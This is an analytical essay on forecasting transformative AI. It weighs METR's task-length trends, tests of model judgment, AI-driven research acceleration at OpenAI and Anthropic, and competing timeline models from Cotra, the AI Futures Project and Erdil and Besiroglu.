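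Patel expects gradual progress. He predicted that AI companies would release something they call continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. The AI 2027 scenario also describes intermediate steps, in which developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on data that includes its work in the real world. Many copies could pool their experience this way, so each would need to learn less on its own. Patel expects diminishing returns from this pooling, because the millionth AI consultant will rarely see anything important that the others missed.

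### METR's tests of judgment

In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff rated the designs and, according to Faisal, judged none good enough to use.

The models had nevertheless improved. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task, but it now rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If no design was usable, the bar must be lower than the standard METR would apply to its own work. These ratings also have no units, so they can't give a doubling time to compare with the one for software tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The suite has only a few such tasks, so one unusual task could change the overall result.

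In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably the same test that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5. That test is based on *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts rated each critique on qualities such as how central its target was to the text, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct, and then gave it an overall rating. A model rates the same critiques and scores better the more closely it agrees with the experts.

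The questions have no accepted answers, and people have argued about most of them for a long time. Cooper and colleagues propose that experts can still agree on whether an argument is good. One example is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from the facts that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. A critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, because a statement about what somebody believes is purely descriptive. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since Aunt Dahlia's belief can only be true if Bertie really ought to marry Madeline. Claude Opus 4 wrongly accepted the critique, rating its strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1.

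Cooper and colleagues describe this as a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Worked examples in the prompt prevented some of these errors. More capable models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, unlike in mathematics and coding.

The dataset is a limited measure of judgment. One of its creators, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score depends heavily on how much it agrees with her. A model could also score well for the wrong reasons, because critiques written by AI tend to be weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

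The test also shows that checking work can be difficult without being slow. An expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short text. Developers could collect many more of these ratings and train a reward model on them, without needing training attempts that last months. Expert time would be the main expense. By contrast, METR's staff can rate an evaluation design soon after reading it, but only later use will show whether it measures anything important.

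METR (2026) found a related weakness in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

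### Research work inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe how well agents do the work their employees need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for inference (running a finished model for its users). A simple division between checkable work and judgment doesn't explain this gap, because developers can test inference code and measure its speed. Some of what holds agents back at OpenAI is therefore ordinary technical difficulty, which short-horizon training may well reduce.

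The same data show roughly how success depends on task length. After an adjustment, Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes. A METR-style curve through that point and the 46% figure has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On METR's own tasks, the best models' horizon was about a work week, roughly 18 times as long.

Progress on the real tasks may still have been fast. If the curve had the same slope in March, the rise from 23% to 46% means the 50% horizon grew about fivefold in seven months. It would have doubled about every three months, slightly faster than on METR's tasks. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. Both could be true if agents got better at long tasks while still failing at some short ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers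 probably hand over harder work as agents improve.

Researchers had already chosen the tasks in these figures. An earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Epoch AI tested for more complete automation with its InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" based on the early evidence.

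### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do.

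There is good evidence that a gap exists, but much less that it is growing. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed, while the same generation of models completed week-long software tasks. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Naam's comparison suggests a widening gap, but it is between two kinds of research task, many of which a program could check. On evaluation design, models moved from clearly below METR's bar to slightly above it within a year, but no common scale exists for comparing that improvement with a tenfold increase in task length.

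According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' results on METR's open-ended tasks and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. For a forecaster, the rate of improvement on such tasks matters more than the current gap. If models meet each successive standard with a delay of a year or two, slow feedback postpones transformative AI only a little. If they stop improving at "borderline", developers will need the different training that Cotra and Patel have in mind.

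### What the 2026 proofs support

The strongest evidence against a narrow view of short-horizon training comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, followed in November.

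These proofs support the premise that skill carries over to tasks much longer than those in training. Experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, so no developer could have trained a model on worked solutions to them. Finding a proof also takes some of the judgment that critics think models can't acquire. A mathematician has to decide which partial results to pursue long before knowing whether they will help, and the models must have done this or found a substitute.

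One possible substitute for judgment is to make many attempts. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. With such a checker, even an unreliable model can be useful. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker will identify it. Company strategies have no such checker, so if a model proposed 300 of them and three were excellent, its users would still have to work out which three.

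The proofs are much weaker evidence that skills of this kind are enough for transformative effects, because people had already stated the conjectures precisely and agreed that they were important. The models also didn't need to learn how a particular laboratory works or wait a year for a result. We can't tell from a proof how long the model's training attempts were, so we also can't tell how much compute the carry-over saved.

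The evidence applies to some parts of AI research more than others. Searching for a faster training algorithm resembles searching for a proof, because a program can measure the speed of each candidate and discard the failures. Deciding what to measure is closer to the open-ended task on which Mythos 5 chose badly, and a mistake in that decision could make thousands of successful experiments useless.

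## How forecasters turn this evidence into dates

To turn an argument about capabilities into a date, a forecaster has to decide how capable AI must become and estimate how fast it is improving. Some forecasters measure the progress still needed in training compute, others in the length of tasks AI can complete or in how much AI speeds up its own development. Slow feedback affects each kind of forecast differently.

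### Waiting for compute to become affordable

Cotra's 2020 forecast compared the compute a transformative model would need with the compute a developer could buy. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit.

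In the short range, Cotra's median requirement was 10³¹ FLOP. By 2036, the largest training run would cost about $45 billion and buy about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and better algorithms would have cut the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁹. The table gives the results of the same calculation for all three ranges, but leaves out the wide uncertainty around each median, which her full model included.

| Range | Median requirement in 2020 | Halving time | Most that algorithms could save | Year affordable |
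|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years | 100-fold | 2036 |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |

Moving from the short range to the medium one delays the date by eight years, but moving from medium to long adds another 19. Budgets reach their ceiling by the early 2040s, and algorithms stop yielding further savings by about 2047. After that, developers have to wait for cheaper chips and economic growth. Slow feedback therefore delays the date much more if the spending boom ends before AI becomes transformative.

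Cotra combined all her estimates into a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Much of that spread comes from her uncertainty about how well training on short tasks carries over to long ones.

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most of the work in machine learning, rather than almost everything a remote worker does, since faster AI research would soon produce the other abilities. Machine learning also suits training on short tasks unusually well, because so much of the thinking behind a program is visible in its code.

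She no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn long, unfamiliar tasks efficiently, though she had still seen little evidence that models could do so without expensive meta-learning. She also made a smaller correction because a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed, a difference of a little under three years at the growth rates she used.

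### What went wrong with the 2052 date

In a retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected about 30% a year, but the true figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a goal that researchers couldn't test directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

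As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Tom Davidson had updated Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI's contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With the corrected growth figures, his version gives 2030.

Faster growth also makes the dispute about feedback less important for the date. If a thousandfold longer horizon requires a thousand times more compute, that increase takes 5.4 years at the slower growth rate and 2.9 years at the faster one. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if he keeps only the estimate based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

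But he goes too far when he argues that METR's results are evidence against the short range because AI already does tasks that take people hours. A model trained on very quick feedback could still complete day-long tasks if its skill carried over to them.

### Whether the brain can supply a date

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected Cotra's whole approach. The essay opens with an imagined 1988 conversation in which the roboticist Hans Moravec projects strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can work out when AI will arrive from the computing power of the brain, because an AI would use its compute quite differently and the amount it needs depends on discoveries not yet made. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first.

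Karnofsky replied that the estimate is useful as a bound. If developers could reach transformative AI by a certain year just by scaling up known methods, a new method could only bring the date forward. This reasoning holds as long as the estimate for known methods isn't too low.

Cotra's method has so far held up better than her date. Alexander points out that progress has continued to follow measurable trends, without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. But the input that made her date wrong, algorithmic progress, had nothing to do with biology. The method also leaves a lot of room for judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, recalls that at the time he changed the values he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030.

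The faster compute grows, the less the biological estimate matters. If the brain does ten times more computing than Cotra thought, her formula requires about 63 times more training compute. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that adds less than two years to the forecast. If growth slowed, the estimate would matter much more and Yudkowsky's objection would be much stronger.

### Extending the trend in task length

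A forecaster can estimate a date without reference to the brain by extending METR's trend until it reaches some threshold. In November 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, the length has to double about 5.6 times. That takes about 20 months, which gives July 2028.

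The table shows how the date changes with the threshold and the doubling time. The last two rows use an assumed 80% horizon of about eight hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year, 50% success | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| One year, 80% success | 8.0 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
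| Three years, 80% success | 9.6 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

Earlier calculations of this kind quickly became outdated. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, and projected 80% success on month-long tasks in 2029. A calculation that starts from eight-hour tasks in November 2026 and doubles the length every 3.6 months reaches the same threshold in early 2028.

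How slow feedback affects the forecast depends on which tasks the forecaster chooses. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days. A forecaster who chose year-long tasks of this kind as the threshold might conclude that AI had already reached it. There is no comparable trend to extend for work that takes months to judge.

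### Why the AI Futures Project changed its measure

The AI Futures Project used METR's trend to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo originally thought this required an 80% horizon of three years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that he lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

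If the doubling time stays at four months, cutting the threshold from three years to one brings the date forward by only about six months. But a forecaster who reacts to an impressive model by both lowering the threshold and raising the growth rate may count some of the same evidence twice.

By August, the group preferred a different measure, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how much faster successive doublings will come as models improve, and this assumption can change the forecast date enormously.

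They now put the most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

Months remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and D is the doubling time of u − 1 in months. Kokotajlo's central values were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5. With these values, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

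This measure has a clear target and comes from real work, including tasks that no program can score, but nobody knows today's uplift. A developer study by METR (2026) found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. With the other values unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

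Output figures are hard to interpret too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

The AI Futures Project also made a forecast from the revenue of the leading AI company, and found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. The agreement is only modest support because the same people chose the inputs, though Kokotajlo said he guessed his inputs before working out the results.

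The authors still disagreed about how long the wait might be.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo made only small changes to the model's results. Lifland moved his dates later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes, and because developers might run short of training data in areas where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. Halstead worried that models' reliability and judgment might improve more slowly than their technical skill. His worry and Lifland's concern about data are both doubts about whether progress will carry over to work that is hard to check.

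### METR's measurement at Anthropic

A third method starts from how much AI research has already sped up. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

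The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

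METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but other causes are hard to rule out. Epoch AI found that the switch to reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and made performance grow two to three times as fast as before. But the switch can't easily explain the whole increase at Anthropic, because METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models.

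Internal data affected the result because the unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could draw that conclusion.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are therefore a reason for caution about the size of the acceleration, though even the full evidence might not settle the question.

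Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

### From a faster laboratory to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that AI's contribution made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly the figure obtained by attributing 80% of the measured increase to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

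Speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires making each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs compute for experiments, and researchers don't get more chips by working faster.

All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached the date for the AI researcher in several ways:

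| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
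| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up work on its successors. That date moves later if the runs must also match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that speed-up implies slower growth than most of the selected runs had. Several of the other methods also depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, so an error in either would affect more than one row.

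Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, drew a similar conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, though she called this a naive extrapolation.

These forecasts depend most on the premise that skill at AI research is enough to start a process that produces all the other capabilities. METR's measurement covers well-specified tasks, while choosing research directions remains much harder to score. If such choices take up a fifth of researchers' time and AI can't speed them up, researchers could work at most five times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. The present acceleration is compatible with that limit, so it can't show whether the same kind of training will teach AI to choose research directions. If it does, 2027 is plausible.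 If people have to wait months to learn which directions were good, research could speed up several times over and still depend on people for years.

### The case for the 2040s

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, gave much later dates in a 2025 interview with Patel. Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can in about 2045. Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier.

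They argued that no existing trend leads directly to full automation. AI had automated so little of the economy that extending that trend would give a date centuries away, which they also rejected. They preferred to count the major abilities AI had gained and ask how many were still missing. Over about ten years, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had learned to play complex games, use language, and reason about mathematics and code. That is roughly one major ability for every three orders of magnitude.

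Besiroglu thought full automation might also require staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and other media as humans do. But he expected only three or four more orders of magnitude of compute growth before AI took up a substantial share of world output. At the past rate of progress, that would produce about one more ability. The rest would have to come from slower compute growth or better methods.

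Patel objected that the latest abilities had needed little extra compute, perhaps 1% more to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot or teach it to reason. Besiroglu replied that these steps only looked easy because of everything developers had built beforehand. Nobody could have trained a reasoning model in 2015, because that required far larger computers, trillions of tokens of text and much more efficient software. Independent action might look just as simple in hindsight and still take years to achieve.

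Patel also cited METR's trend. Erdil thought that skill in one narrow environment was poor evidence of general skill, because AI had already mastered StarCraft without becoming able to play an unfamiliar game. Claude could explain how to get through a cave in *Pokémon Red*, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game. Erdil also thought people underestimated how many abilities a job requires. An AI that can book flights doesn't replace a travel agent, who spends most of the day on other things.

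These forecasters disagree with the AI Futures Project about how well progress carries over from one kind of work to another and from short tasks to long ones. Software horizons have since grown from about an hour to a week, so coherence on long tasks improved much faster than a 2045 date would suggest. But METR's much shorter horizons for work on a computer screen support these forecasters' view that progress in software doesn't transfer evenly. Counting abilities is also a very rough method, since the answer depends on how finely the forecaster divides them.

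After a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil had moved his median for full automation to 2040 by November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. These probabilities are a better comparison than the dates 2040 and 2027, which are for different milestones. Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not large.

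Patel has changed his view more. In 2025, he argued that companies got little humanlike labour out of language models because the models lacked basic abilities, not because managers were slow-moving (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). His long timelines depended on the premise that transformative AI must learn on the job. By November 2026, he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

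One of Erdil's forecasts can be tested sooner. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by 2027. In 2025, Besiroglu said he would substantially change his mind about how many abilities AI still lacked if it finished an arbitrary new Steam game with no guides to learn from.
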